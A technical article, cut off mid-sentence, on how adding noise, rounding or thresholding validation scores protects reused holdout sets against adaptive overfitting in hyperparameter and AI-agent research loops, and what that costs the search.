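# What noisy, rounded or thresholded validation scores cost an automated search

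## Why validation scores are made less precise, and what a search needs from them

Machine-learning models have settings that training does not determine, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), the number of layers and the way the data is prepared. Engineers have long used programs to do much of the work of choosing them. Such a program proposes a version of the model, trains it, scores it on examples that were not used in training, and tries again. AI agents now run the same cycle, but they can rewrite the training code as well as adjust the settings. A *candidate* is anything the search proposes and has scored, whether a configuration, a program or a finished model.

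A search scores every candidate on the same examples, so after enough attempts it can find one that improves on those examples but not on others. One defence is to return less precise scores by adding random error, rounding, or responding only when a candidate clearly beats the best so far. But the search uses the scores to decide what to try next, so making them less precise can also slow it down or mislead it.

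### Training data, holdout and fresh data

Practitioners divide their labelled examples (inputs with the right answers attached) into parts. The learning algorithm fits the model to the *training data*. The *holdout*, or validation set, stays out of training, and the search uses it only to score candidates. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a survey by Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), defines the search as the attempt to find the settings with the lowest error on the holdout. It adds that measuring how well the winner generalizes takes a third set, *fresh data*, which consists of labelled examples from the same source that neither training nor search has used.

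A third set is necessary because a holdout score is an unbiased estimate only while the candidate does not depend on the holdout. The first candidate meets that condition, but the second may not if the search used the first one's score to choose it. Hardt (2015) made this point in *The reusable holdout* about machine-learning competitions, where teams revise their models after every look at the leaderboard, and extended it to the internal benchmarks that companies reuse. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) raises the same concern about research agents that repeatedly optimize one signal.

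Validation scores can reveal the labels they are computed from, even when each attempt returns only a single number. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed this with a simulated attack on a leaderboard. The test set had 12,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attacker knew none of them and submitted random guesses. Each submission gets about half of the 4,000 scored labels right, with a usual deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The attacker keeps the submissions that scored at least half and then, for each example, takes the answer that most of them gave. On average, a kept submission is right on 50.6% of the scored labels, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined answers are right on about 61% of the scored labels after 1,000 submissions and about 71% after 4,000. On the other 8,000 labels, they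 stay at chance. Kaggle, the competition platform whose scoring rule the simulation copied, rounded scores to five decimal places, which did nothing to stop this.

Reusing a holdout set can inflate its scores even when nobody cheats. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label assigned by coin flip. They simulated an analyst who picked the features that correlated most with the label in the training data, dropped those whose correlation did not hold up in the holdout, and combined the rest, which is roughly what a sensible analyst would do. With 500 features, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

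Such gains are called *adaptive overfitting*. They come from fitting the particular examples in a reused holdout, and they vanish on fresh data. Both demonstrations are extreme, because the attacker in one wanted to overfit and the data in the other held nothing to learn. Ordinary benchmark reuse has produced surprisingly little adaptive overfitting, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

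Real searches can still lose most of an apparent gain on test data. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents edit a strong baseline, then scored each selected version once on test labels that the agents had never read. On a suite of 22 drug-property tasks, the best change to the model code improved on the baseline by an average of 0.041 (about 4% of the baseline's score) on validation data but only 0.003 on the test, a drop they consider consistent with selection among noisy scores. In another suite, adding outside training data raised the validation score by 0.022 but lowered the test score by 0.019, and they suspect that the new data came from a different distribution. Blurring the scores may help with the first failure but does nothing about the second, because even an infinitely large holdout would mislead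 the search.

### One score in protected form

An image classifier that gets 9,437 of 10,000 holdout images right has a holdout score of 0.9437. Its *true score* is the share it would get right over all the images the source could supply, which nobody observes directly. The difference between the two scores is *sampling error*, typically about 0.0023 for a holdout of this size. The final digits of 0.9437 therefore depend more on which images are in the holdout than on the classifier, which is the argument for withholding them. But two similar candidates tend to fail on the same images, so the difference between their scores can be more reliable than either score alone.

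With *added noise*, the scoring program adds a random error, say with a standard deviation of 0.005, to the score before returning it. The search might receive 0.9391. If it submitted the same classifier again and the program drew a new error, it might receive 0.9462.

Rounding replaces a score with the nearest multiple of a fixed *rounding step*. A step of 0.01 turns 0.9437 into 0.94, and a step of 0.005 turns it into 0.945. With the 0.01 step, a score of 0.9410 also becomes 0.94, so the search could not tell the two classifiers apart.

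With a threshold, the feedback depends on how a candidate compares with the *incumbent*, the best candidate accepted so far. Suppose the incumbent scores 0.9420 and a candidate must beat it by an *acceptance margin* of 0.005. The new classifier is ahead by only 0.0017, so the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard rule, returns the old 0.9420. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit version returns only "not improved". Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, instead applies its threshold to the gap between training and holdout scores.

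Any score that has passed through one of these steps is a *protected score*:

protected score = true score + sampling error + change made by the protection

A search receives only the left-hand side. Its operator cares about the first term on the right.

A less precise score protects the holdout because a search can fit only to the information it receives. An exact accuracy on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, which is a little over 13 bits of information. Rounding to steps of 0.01 leaves 101 values, or under 7 bits, and "improved or not" leaves one bit. With fewer possible answers, the holdout could have led the search to fewer different candidates, so there are fewer chances that one of them fits by luck. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving the software around an AI agent, uses this kind of count to bound how much better the selected version can look on validation loss than it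 is. By its count, a list of which validation tasks changed outcome can reveal far more than a single loss does. Added noise works differently, by blurring the contribution of each example, so that replacing one example in the holdout would hardly change the odds of any reported score.

### What each search does with a score

The same loss of precision hurts some searches more than others, because they put the number to different uses.

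**Random search** draws every candidate from a fixed distribution over the settings and at the end returns the one with the best score. No score influences a later draw. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that if an eighth of the possible settings are good, 23 draws have a 95% chance of including a good one. Whether the search then returns a good one depends on the scores. The scores need to give the right order only near the top of the list, because errors further down don't affect which candidate is returned. Random search is still subject to the winner's curse, in which the best-scoring of several noisy candidates tends to be worse than its score suggests.

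**Successive halving** uses scores to eliminate candidates. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as giving every candidate the same small amount of training, scoring them all, discarding the worst half, and repeating with more training for the survivors until one remains. Many versions keep a third instead of a half. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which 81 candidates shrink to 27, 9, 3 and then 1, while the training for each survivor triples at every cut. Elimination is final, so a good candidate that draws an unlucky score in the first round never gets the longer training that would have shown its quality. Even without bad luck, first-round scores are poor guides because they come from partly trained models.

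Li and colleagues' Hyperband algorithm hedges against cutting candidates too early by running successive halving several times. The runs range from many candidates with brief first trials to a few candidates that train in full from the start. With the usual settings and a maximum of 81 units of training, the five runs begin with 81, 34, 15, 8 and 5 candidates. Together they make 206 scorings of 143 candidates on the holdout, and most of those scorings lead to a cut.

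**Bayesian optimization** fits a statistical model to the scores of the candidates tried so far, then uses it to predict the score of any untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule then picks the next candidate, commonly by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the incumbent if every shortfall counted as zero. Franceschi and colleagues describe such methods as needing far fewer evaluations than random search but working largely in sequence. They cite the tuning of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where this kind of search raised the win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5% (a 2018 result). The size of a score matters as well as its rank. A drop from 0.94 to 0.70 steers the search away from a whole region of settings, while a drop to 0.93 does not, though the order of the candidates is the same in both cases.

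**Keep-if-better loops** change the incumbent, score the result, and keep the change if the score rose. A simple script can run such a loop, and it has become a standard pattern for AI agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for about five minutes, reads the validation metric, and commits the edit or rolls it back. The agent instructions in *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks, are stricter, allowing only one change at a time and requiring an exact reversal unless the validation metric beats the best so far. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) presents a system in which several candidates branch from one incumbent and run in parallel, and the incumbent changes only when the whole round has finished.

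*The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes the success of the pattern to a signal that is scalar and unambiguous, since the validation loss either fell or it did not. That is true of the loss on the holdout, but after a small change it can be hard to tell whether the true loss fell too. This gets harder as a loop goes on, because fewer changes help. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, found in public logs of such loops that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards. Loops often run well past that; those in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) typically took 50 to 200 iterations. In most iterations of a long loop, therefore, a change is more likely than not to be unhelpful, and each unhelpful change has some chance of a lucky score. Accepting one also makes later progress harder, because real improvements then have to beat the lucky score.

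### Three measures of cost

*Regret at equal budget* compares the regret of two searches run on the same budget. Regret is the true score of the best available candidate minus that of the candidate the search returns. Suppose the best available classifier has a true score of 0.9500, a search with exact scores returns one at 0.9470, and the same search with protected scores returns one at 0.9455. Their regrets are 0.0030 and 0.0045, so the protection added 0.0015 of regret. In practice nobody knows the best available candidate, but the added regret equals the gap between the true scores of the two returned candidates, which a large enough set of fresh data can estimate. A protected search should be judged against the search with exact scores, not against zero regret, because the search with exact scores has some regret too.

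*Extra evaluations needed for an equal result* expresses the loss as additional compute. If the exact search reaches a true score of 0.9470 after 100 candidates and the protected one needs 140, the loss is 40 training runs, or 200 minutes for a loop with five-minute runs. This is often the easiest measure to convert to a cost, but it is undefined if the protected search never reaches the same score. That may happen when the search discards every gain below its acceptance margin and all the remaining gains are small.

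*Real improvements missed* is the number of candidates that were truly better than the incumbent but that the search refused or eliminated. It suits keep-if-better loops and successive halving, where each score triggers a decision. Of 20 real improvements, an exact rule might accept 15 and a rule with a margin 9, so the misses rise from 5 to 11. The count means little without the number of accepted candidates that were no better, since a rule that accepts everything misses nothing. A missed gain of 0.0001 also counts the same as a missed gain of 0.01, so a loop can miss many improvements and still end with low regret if the missed ones are small.

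Less precise validation scores reduce overfitting, which inflates the winner's reported score. One test on fresh data at the end also corrects the report, without making the validation scores less precise. Ning and colleagues took this approach, leaving the search unrestricted and certifying its result afterwards. But a final test cannot recover the runs that the search spent fitting quirks of the holdout, or a better candidate that it passed over. For an operator with enough labels for a final test, preventing those losses is the only benefit of less precise scores. An operator without spare labels also gets a more trustworthy report.

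The task is then to set the precision of the scores so that the harm prevented by reducing overfitting exceeds the progress lost to vaguer answers. Comparing regret at equal budget accounts for both effects, because the regret of the search with exact scores includes the damage from its own overfitting. If the search with less precise scores has lower regret, the protection did more good than harm. Where the exact search would hardly have overfitted, even mild protection can leave the operator with a worse model.

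## Measuring the error a score already has

One percentage point of added noise is much larger than the error in a validation score accurate to 0.3 points, but it makes little difference to a score that already varies by four points between identical runs. An operator should therefore measure the existing error before choosing any protection. That error comes from the limited size of the holdout, randomness in training and scoring, and how the examples were split between training and holdout.

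### Sampling error

Suppose a classifier gets each holdout example right with probability p. A single example contributes a 1 or a 0 to the score, with variance v = p(1 − p). The average of n independent examples has variance v/n, and the square root of that is the typical sampling error. For 5,000 examples and an accuracy of 0.94:

v = 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564

sampling error = √(0.0564 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0034, or 0.34 points

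Halving the error takes four times as many examples. For a loss, or any other score that averages over examples, v is the variance of the per-example values, and one evaluation gives every number in the formula.

The formula assumes independent examples. Ten scans of one patient carry less information than one scan each of ten patients, so with grouped data the operator should first average within each patient and then set n to the number of patients.

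### Variation between identical runs

The random seed used in training determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model several times, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually report, which covers only sampling error.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, build this measurement into a loop where a language model tunes spacecraft-control policies. The loop runs a fixed baseline configuration with K different seeds and measures every later gain in units of σ, the standard deviation of the K scores. They warn that K must be large enough, because σ is itself an estimate. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true σ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five seeds,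 and from 0.76 to 1.5 times with twenty.

Some candidates, such as language-model agents and robot policies, can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next without any retraining. For these, the operator should measure the spread from scoring one finished candidate several times and, separately, the spread from repeating the whole procedure that produced it. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), which automates the setup of language-model agents, reports standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.009 from scoring finished candidates three times each, and 0.152 from repeating the whole setup three times. The last figure is roughly 20 times the other two, although three repeats give only rough estimates.

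Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, took both measurements on a much larger scale. They made 1,030 independent runs of methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or surrounding code. Re-scoring an unchanged result gave a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The true quality of the results varied by 0 to 12.3 points between runs of the same method.

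Which of these counts as error depends on what the operator will deploy. If the operator will deploy the finished model, a lucky training run is a real advantage, and only the re-scoring noise is error. If the operator plans to retrain the winning code, perhaps on more data, the luck of the seed will not carry over, and both count as error.

### Variation between data splits

A third set of runs changes the split between training data and holdout. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and hyperparameter choices all markedly affected results. They also found that varying more of these sources brought an imperfect estimate closer to the ideal one, with about a 51st of the ideal procedure's computation. It therefore makes sense to change the seed and the split together.

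The operator pools the training data and the holdout, draws a new split, retrains the baseline with a new seed, and repeats this several times. If the spread of scores is close to what sampling error and seed noise produce together (the square root of the sum of their squares), the choice of split adds little variation. A much larger spread means either that the result depends heavily on which examples the model trained on, or that the holdout examples are less independent than the sampling error formula requires. Some of these models have trained on examples from the real holdout, so the operator must keep them and their scores away from the search.

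New splits must keep related examples on the same side. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) kept each patient's images on one side of the split in several imaging tasks and grouped molecules by core structure. A random split would have put near-copies on both sides and made the scores look better and steadier than they were.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) shows how much the choice of holdout can matter. It evaluated eight checkpoints (saved stages of training) of one robot policy on ten simulated tasks, using five tasks for selection and five as a locked test. Different checkpoints scored best in the two halves. Every method that chose by score did 5.6 to 10.0 points worse on the locked tasks than taking the last checkpoint, and a larger evaluation budget barely helped. Re-scoring on the selection tasks, however many times, could not have revealed that the locked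 tasks favored a different checkpoint. The comparison covered only one training run, and its last checkpoint happened to be the best, which is the most favorable case for always taking the last one.

### Errors that two candidates share

Most decisions in a search compare two candidates, and similar candidates tend to fail on the same examples. A *paired comparison* compares the candidates example by example, so this overlap cancels part of the sampling error.

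For each example, let d be +1 if only the new candidate gets it right, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. Let q be the share of examples on which d is not zero, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. The average of d is then Δ and the average of d² is q, which gives

variance of the measured difference = (q − Δ²) / n

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same expression for language models that rewrite their own instructions. The Δ² term hardly matters for small gains, since it is 0.0001 for a one-point gain. Only the examples on which the candidates disagree contribute to the measured difference. If they disagree on 200 of 5,000 examples (4%), the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.04 / 5,000), or 0.28 points. The difference between two scores from separate holdouts of that size would have a standard deviation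 of 0.47 points.

Pairing reduces the variance more when the candidates make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a baseline for independent mistakes, in which two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ would both be right or both be wrong on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of examples. At 6% error each, they would disagree on 11.3% of examples, and pairing would not reduce the variance. Real models agree much more often. For models with an error rate of 24.4% on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, the paper works with agreement of at least 85%, compared with 63% for independent mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which pairing cuts the variance by a third without collecting any more answers.

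Later measurements show why an operator should count disagreements instead of assuming a figure. Hu and Tang found per-item variances from about 0.03 to 0.2 when models rewrote their instructions, because a rewrite changes many answers. On 5,000 examples, a variance of 0.2 would give a paired comparison an error of 0.63 points, more than twice the error at 4% disagreement.

Errors from training seeds, random behaviour during scoring and fresh added noise do not cancel when two candidates are compared, because each candidate gets separate random draws. Giving both candidates the same seed seldom helps, because a change to the model's size, for example, makes that seed produce different initial weights.

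When a search compares several candidates with one incumbent, the random error in the incumbent's score affects every comparison. Hu and Tang estimated that such shared error made up between 40% and 56% of the variance in a measured gain. It cannot change which candidate ranks first, but it can make all of them look better than the incumbent.

### Effective holdout size

Let τ be the standard deviation of the added noise. A protected score then has variance v/n + τ². A holdout of m examples without added noise gives variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective holdout size:

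m = n / (1 + n·τ²/v)

In the example, one point of noise means τ = 0.01, so n·τ²/v = 5,000 × 0.0001 / 0.0564 = 8.87. The effective holdout size is 5,000 / 9.87, or about 507 examples, so a single noisy score on all 5,000 examples is about as precise as a noise-free score on 507.

In a paired comparison with fresh noise on both scores, the noise adds 2τ² to the variance, and the disagreement rate q replaces v. With 4% disagreement, m = 5,000 / (1 + 5,000 × 0.0002 / 0.04) = 5,000 / 26, or about 192 examples. The loss is greater than for a single score because pairing removes much of the sampling error but none of the added noise.

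| Added noise (standard deviation) | Effective examples, one score | Effective examples, paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4,593 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 points | 3,217 | 1,951 |
| 0.5 points | 1,555 | 690 |
| 1 point | 507 | 192 |

For a single score, added noise halves the holdout's effective size when it equals the sampling error, which is 0.34 points here. For a paired comparison, 0.2 points of added noise has the same effect.

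Effective holdout size leaves out seed noise, so the table overstates the damage in a search with a lot of seed noise. Suppose scores from repeated seeds on the same holdout have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between single runs of two candidates then has a standard deviation of at least 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one point to both scores raises it to 1.58, a little over twice as much. Without seed noise, the same added noise would raise it from 0.28 to 1.44, about five times as much.

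### What repetition can remove

If each query draws fresh noise, a search can average it out by resubmitting the same candidate. The mean of k scores has noise of τ/√k, so 100 queries reduce noise of one point to 0.1, and each query requires only a scoring call. An operator who relies on added noise must therefore limit the number of queries or store each noisy score and return it whenever the same candidate is resubmitted. Scores should be stored by the candidate's predictions, because an agent can change a comment in the code and submit what looks like a new program.

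Sampling error does not shrink in this way, because every query uses the same 5,000 examples. Averaging leads to the exact holdout score, which typically still differs from the true score by about 0.34 points. Only new labelled examples reduce that gap, and adaptive overfitting widens it. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final instruction's accuracy was 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 examples than on 600 fresh ones. With 256 reused examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

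Seed noise averages out over repeated runs, but each repeat requires another training run. Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula for how many runs each of two methods needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number is about 16 times the variance of a single run's score, divided by the square of the difference. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a half-point gain takes 16 runs per method. In their survey of nine papers, new methods led their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points, and confirming a lead of that size would take between 5 and 23 runs, depending on the benchmark. None of the results they surveyed included a variance estimate.

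### How current loops calibrate their noise floor

The noise floor, σ, is the standard deviation of the score across runs of unchanged code. In Gao and colleagues' system, a team of agents runs experiments in parallel from a shared incumbent called the champion. One of its tasks is the five-minute language-model training run from Karpathy's AutoResearch, scored in bits per byte of validation text (lower is better). A candidate that beats the champion by more than 2σ replaces it immediately. If the gain is positive but smaller, the system trains the candidate again with a second seed and promotes it only if both runs beat the champion.

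The system spends no experiments purely on calibration. Each second-seed rerun leaves a pair of scores for identical code, and once it has three pairs the system estimates σ from the differences within them:

σ = √( sum of squared differences / (2 × number of pairs) )

After five pairs it locks the value, so that later results do not reclassify earlier decisions. It uses a cautious default band until an estimate exists.

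Five pairs give only a rough estimate of σ. Under the same normal assumption as before, the true value could be between 0.6 and 2.5 times the estimate. Gao and colleagues report 0.0007 bits per byte from rerunning five configurations, while the summary of one search reports 0.0010 from seven pairs. The 2σ band is therefore about 0.0015 or 0.0020 wide, depending on the estimate. That search accepted seven improvements. One was a gain of 0.0019, which falls outside the narrower band but inside the wider one. Three others were gains of between 0.0004 and 0.0006, less than one σ by either estimate, so whether they count as improvements depends on the second run.

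That second run is weaker evidence than it seems. If a change has no effect and the champion's score comes from one ordinary run, the champion's score and the candidate's two scores are equally likely to fall in any order, so the champion's is the worst of the three one time in three. Including the few changes that exceed the band on the first run, the rule promotes about 35% of changes that do nothing, compared with 50% for a rule that accepts any gain. The band itself is also looser than its name suggests, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ and exceeds 2σ by chance about 8% of the time. In practice the rule is stricter than these figures, because a champion that has survived selection usually has a score inflated by luck. Rerunning the champion with new seeds would show by how much.

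Fixing the seed did not make evaluations repeatable in Yu's robot-policy loop. One set of weights, evaluated twice on 100 simulated episodes with the same seed, succeeded in 53% and then 49%. In a separate check, a rerun gave the same total even though 22 of the 100 episodes changed outcome. The seed fixed only how each episode started. By the paired formula, 22% disagreement on 100 episodes gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points for the difference between two evaluations, so a four-point change is ordinary.

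Yu then evaluated one champion twelve times. The scores averaged 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The loop had recorded 63% when it promoted that policy in its second round, and no later intervention beat that score. The starting policy had a reported score of 55%, so most of the apparent eight-point gain was luck. Yu responded by raising the acceptance margin from 8 to 12 points.

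The 3.6-point spread may also understate the total error. The sampling formula gives 5.0 points for 100 independent episodes at that success rate. Twelve repeats are too few to establish that the difference is real, but a smaller spread is expected when every evaluation reuses the same tasks and starting positions, because repetition does not reveal error shared by all the repeats.

### Signs of a wrong noise estimate

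If the error estimate is too low, accepted gains shrink when the operator measures them again. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every intermediate result from 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, using eight attempts per task instead of the search's one. The gains recorded during the searches grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but the re-evaluated gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Both measurements used the same validation tasks, so the searches had been selecting lucky attempts.

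A high acceptance rate is another sign of error in the score. *PACE* (2026) tested loops in which small language-model agents modify themselves. Loops that accepted any increase in the score made 13 to 21 changes per run, and an audit that removed the randomness from the agents' answers classified 72% to 100% of those changes as false acceptances. Loops that applied a statistical test to the same kind of scores accepted fewer than one change per run. A low count alone does not prove that an estimate is right, because a loop that rejects every change also has a low count.

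If a search overestimates the noise in its scores, it can appear stuck while small gains keep reappearing with new seeds. Jain and Linares' loop can do this when it has no measured σ, because it then labels any change smaller than 5% of the best score as noise. On Gao and colleagues' language-model task, where the best score is about 0.98, the threshold would be 0.049. The largest of the seven accepted improvements was 0.009, so the loop would have labelled all of them as noise.

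Comparing pairs of identical runs checks σ directly in both cases. If σ is right, the two scores should differ by more than 1.41σ in about a third of pairs and by more than 2.8σ in about one pair in twenty. The check needs repeating after large improvements because the noise can change too. Raising accuracy from 0.94 to 0.98 on 5,000 examples reduces sampling error from 0.34 to 0.20 percentage points, so a band measured on the original baseline would be too wide.

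## Choosing between added noise, rounding and thresholds

An operator who has measured the existing error can choose whether the scoring program returns a noisy score, a rounded score, or a reply that depends on a threshold, as in Thresholdout, the Ladder and the one-bit ladder. Most of these rules have a proven limit on how far their answers can differ from the true score. This section compares those limits for a holdout of 5,000 examples, a search that makes 1,000 queries, and a 5% chance (β) that the limit fails.

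If the operator had fixed all 1,000 candidates before seeing any score, adaptive overfitting would be impossible. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, would then give, for k queries and n examples,

error ≤ √( ln(2k/β) / (2n) ) = √( ln(40,000) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 points. Blum and Hardt proved that in the worst case no leaderboard rule can improve on the order of this error, √(log k / n).

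At the other extreme, a search designed to exploit the leaderboard gets exact scores. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran a stronger version of the majority-vote attack, which inverts random guesses that score below half instead of discarding them. On 1,000 labels, the combined answers' score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. On 5,000 coin-flip labels, the same attack would score about 64% by a rough calculation, while its true accuracy would remain 50%. Exact scores therefore allow at least 14 points of overfitting in this case.

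### A noisy score

The guarantee for added noise with standard deviation τ rests on *differential privacy*, a property that limits how much any single example can influence a procedure's output. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

When ε and δ are small, each output is almost as likely with one dataset as with the other. Replacing one of 5,000 examples changes accuracy by at most 0.0002, so a little noise is enough to hide the change in a single answer.

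This property limits overfitting. If one holdout example were replaced with a fresh one from the same source, a search that reads private answers would, by definition, be almost as likely to settle on any given candidate. The chosen candidate is therefore about as likely to be right on the holdout example as on the fresh one, so on average its holdout score exceeds its true score by at most about ε, or five percentage points when ε = 0.05.

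Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, rely on two further properties. Anything the search computes from private answers is itself private, so the proof needs no assumption about how the search works. Successive answers also *compose*: m answers with parameter ε are together private with parameter mε. A sharper rule gives

ε_total = ε·√(2m·ln(1/δ′)) + m·ε·(e^ε − 1)

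in return for an extra failure probability δ′. A thousand answers at ε = 0.001 add up to 1.0 by the simple rule, and to about 0.17 by the sharper one with δ′ at one in a million. But an ε of 0.001 per answer requires a lot of noise. With Laplace noise, the usual choice, the scale is 1/(nε), which is 0.2 (20 points) on 5,000 examples.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, derived a tighter limit for normally distributed noise. It adds an overfitting term of roughly √(k/(2β)) / (nτ), which falls as the noise grows, to a noise term of τ·√(ln(4k/β)/2), which rises. With one point of noise (τ = 0.01), the overfitting term alone is about 200 points, although scores only run from 0 to 100. The sum is smallest near nine points of noise, where it is still about 45 points.

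Splitting the holdout and using a new piece for each query often gives a better guarantee than adding noise. With 5,000 holdout examples and ten queries, each piece has 500 examples and the limit on error is about 8 points, compared with about 15 for the best noise setting. With 1,000 queries, each piece has only five examples, and neither method guarantees anything useful. Rogers and colleagues found that noise does better than splitting only when the dataset and the number of queries are both large.

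Part of the 45 points comes from requiring all 1,000 answers to be right at once with 95% confidence, which the proof achieves with a crude inequality. The proven limit on typical error is less pessimistic. On 5,000 examples, Rogers and colleagues built the most damaging single query they could, and the typical error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of that limit, even after 50,000 ordinary queries. The theory is therefore fairly accurate for a search that tries to overfit.

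Noise too small to support a proof still weakens an attack. By the same rough calculation, one point of noise would cut the majority-vote attack's score from 64% to about 58%.

### A rounded score

Rounding has one parameter, the rounding step, and its guarantee comes from counting. Everything a search does depends on the answers it has received (and on things unrelated to the holdout, such as its own random choices). The full sequence of answers is called a *transcript*. If only N transcripts are possible, the search could have arrived at only N different candidates. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them at once, including the one that the search does choose:

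error ≤ √( ln(2N/β) / (2n) )

With a rounding step of 0.01, each answer can take 101 values, so 1,000 answers can form 101^1,000 transcripts. The natural logarithm of that number is about 4,600, and the limit is 68 points.

The attack shows that the weak limit reflects weak protection. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works whenever the rounding error is at most 1/√n, which is 1.4 points here. Rounding to whole points would slightly help the attacker, raising the combined answers' score from 64% to about 66%. This is because the attacker could drop the guesses that round to exactly 50%, which contain the least information.

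The error that rounding adds is easy to estimate. If exact scores fall evenly within a step, the rounding error is equally likely to lie anywhere between minus half a step and plus half a step. The variance of such an error is step²/12, so

rounding error ≈ step / √12

A step of one point adds 0.29 points. Combined with the 0.34 points of sampling error in a 94% accurate classifier, that makes 0.44.

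The approximation fails when the candidates' scores vary by less than about half a step. Late in a search, every candidate might score between 0.9410 and 0.9440, and rounding them all to 0.94 erases their order. Near a rounding boundary, scores of 0.9448 and 0.9452, which are two examples apart, come back as 0.94 and 0.95, so a tiny difference looks like a full point. The formula also fails when the step is below 1/n, because rounding can then leave every accuracy unchanged, as Kaggle's five decimal places did on 4,000 labels.

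### Thresholdout

Thresholdout has three parameters: a threshold T, a noise width w and a budget B. If the gap between a candidate's training and holdout scores is smaller than T, the scoring program returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score plus noise and reduces B by one. When B runs out, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold and to each comparison, so that its answer does not reveal whether a gap close to T is above or below it. All the noise follows the Laplace distribution, with scales of 2w for the returned score, 4w for the threshold and 8w for the comparison.

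The advantage is that only the replies above the threshold use up privacy. Thresholdout as a whole is differentially private with ε = B/(wn), regardless of how many candidates passed the comparison. A search can therefore make an enormous number of queries as long as few of them overfit the training data. To guarantee an error of w from overfitting the holdout, Dwork and colleagues set the budget to B = w²n. (They also give a budget that grows with n², but it is smaller in this case.) For any one answer, then,

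P[ error > T + (t + 1)·w ] ≤ 6·e^(−w²n) + e^(−t/8)

for every positive t. With 5,000 examples and w = 0.01, w²n is 0.5, so the proof does not allow even one noisy holdout score. The setting with the smallest limit has w near 0.036 and a budget of six, and its limit is 96 points plus T for a single answer.

The synthetic experiment used much lighter settings. Dwork and colleagues scored the same analyst on their coin-flip labels, where an ordinary holdout had reported over 63% accuracy, this time through Thresholdout with T = 0.04, w = 0.01 and normal rather than Laplace noise. They say these values are lower than the proof needs. By their formula, a holdout of 10,000 would allow only one correction at that width. Over 100 runs, Thresholdout still prevented the classifier from overfitting the holdout, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 0.04, the width of the threshold.

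They then made 20 of the features slightly informative by shifting each one's average by 0.06 in the direction of the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. In this experiment, Thresholdout removed false gains without hiding real ones, but the simulated analyst followed a fixed two-step recipe rather than running a long search.

Thresholdout is poorly suited to modern tuning loops because large models often fit their training data almost perfectly. A classifier that scores 0.995 on the training data and 0.9436 on the holdout has a gap of about 0.05. With a threshold of T = 0.04, every such candidate uses up budget, and six would exhaust the budget that the proof allows. If the training score is 0.96 instead, Thresholdout returns 0.96 and uses no budget, but the search ranks candidates by how well they fit the training data.

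### The Ladder

The Ladder releases a new score only when a candidate beats the last released score by a margin η, and it rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of η. With η = 0.005, it reports a current best model that scored 0.9420 as 0.940. If the next candidate scores 0.9436, the Ladder returns 0.940 again because the candidate is below 0.945.

This guarantee also comes from counting. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by steps of η only about 1/η times. To describe a whole transcript it is enough to list the queries at which the score rose and the values it rose to, which leaves at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) transcripts. With probability 1 − β, the released score is therefore within

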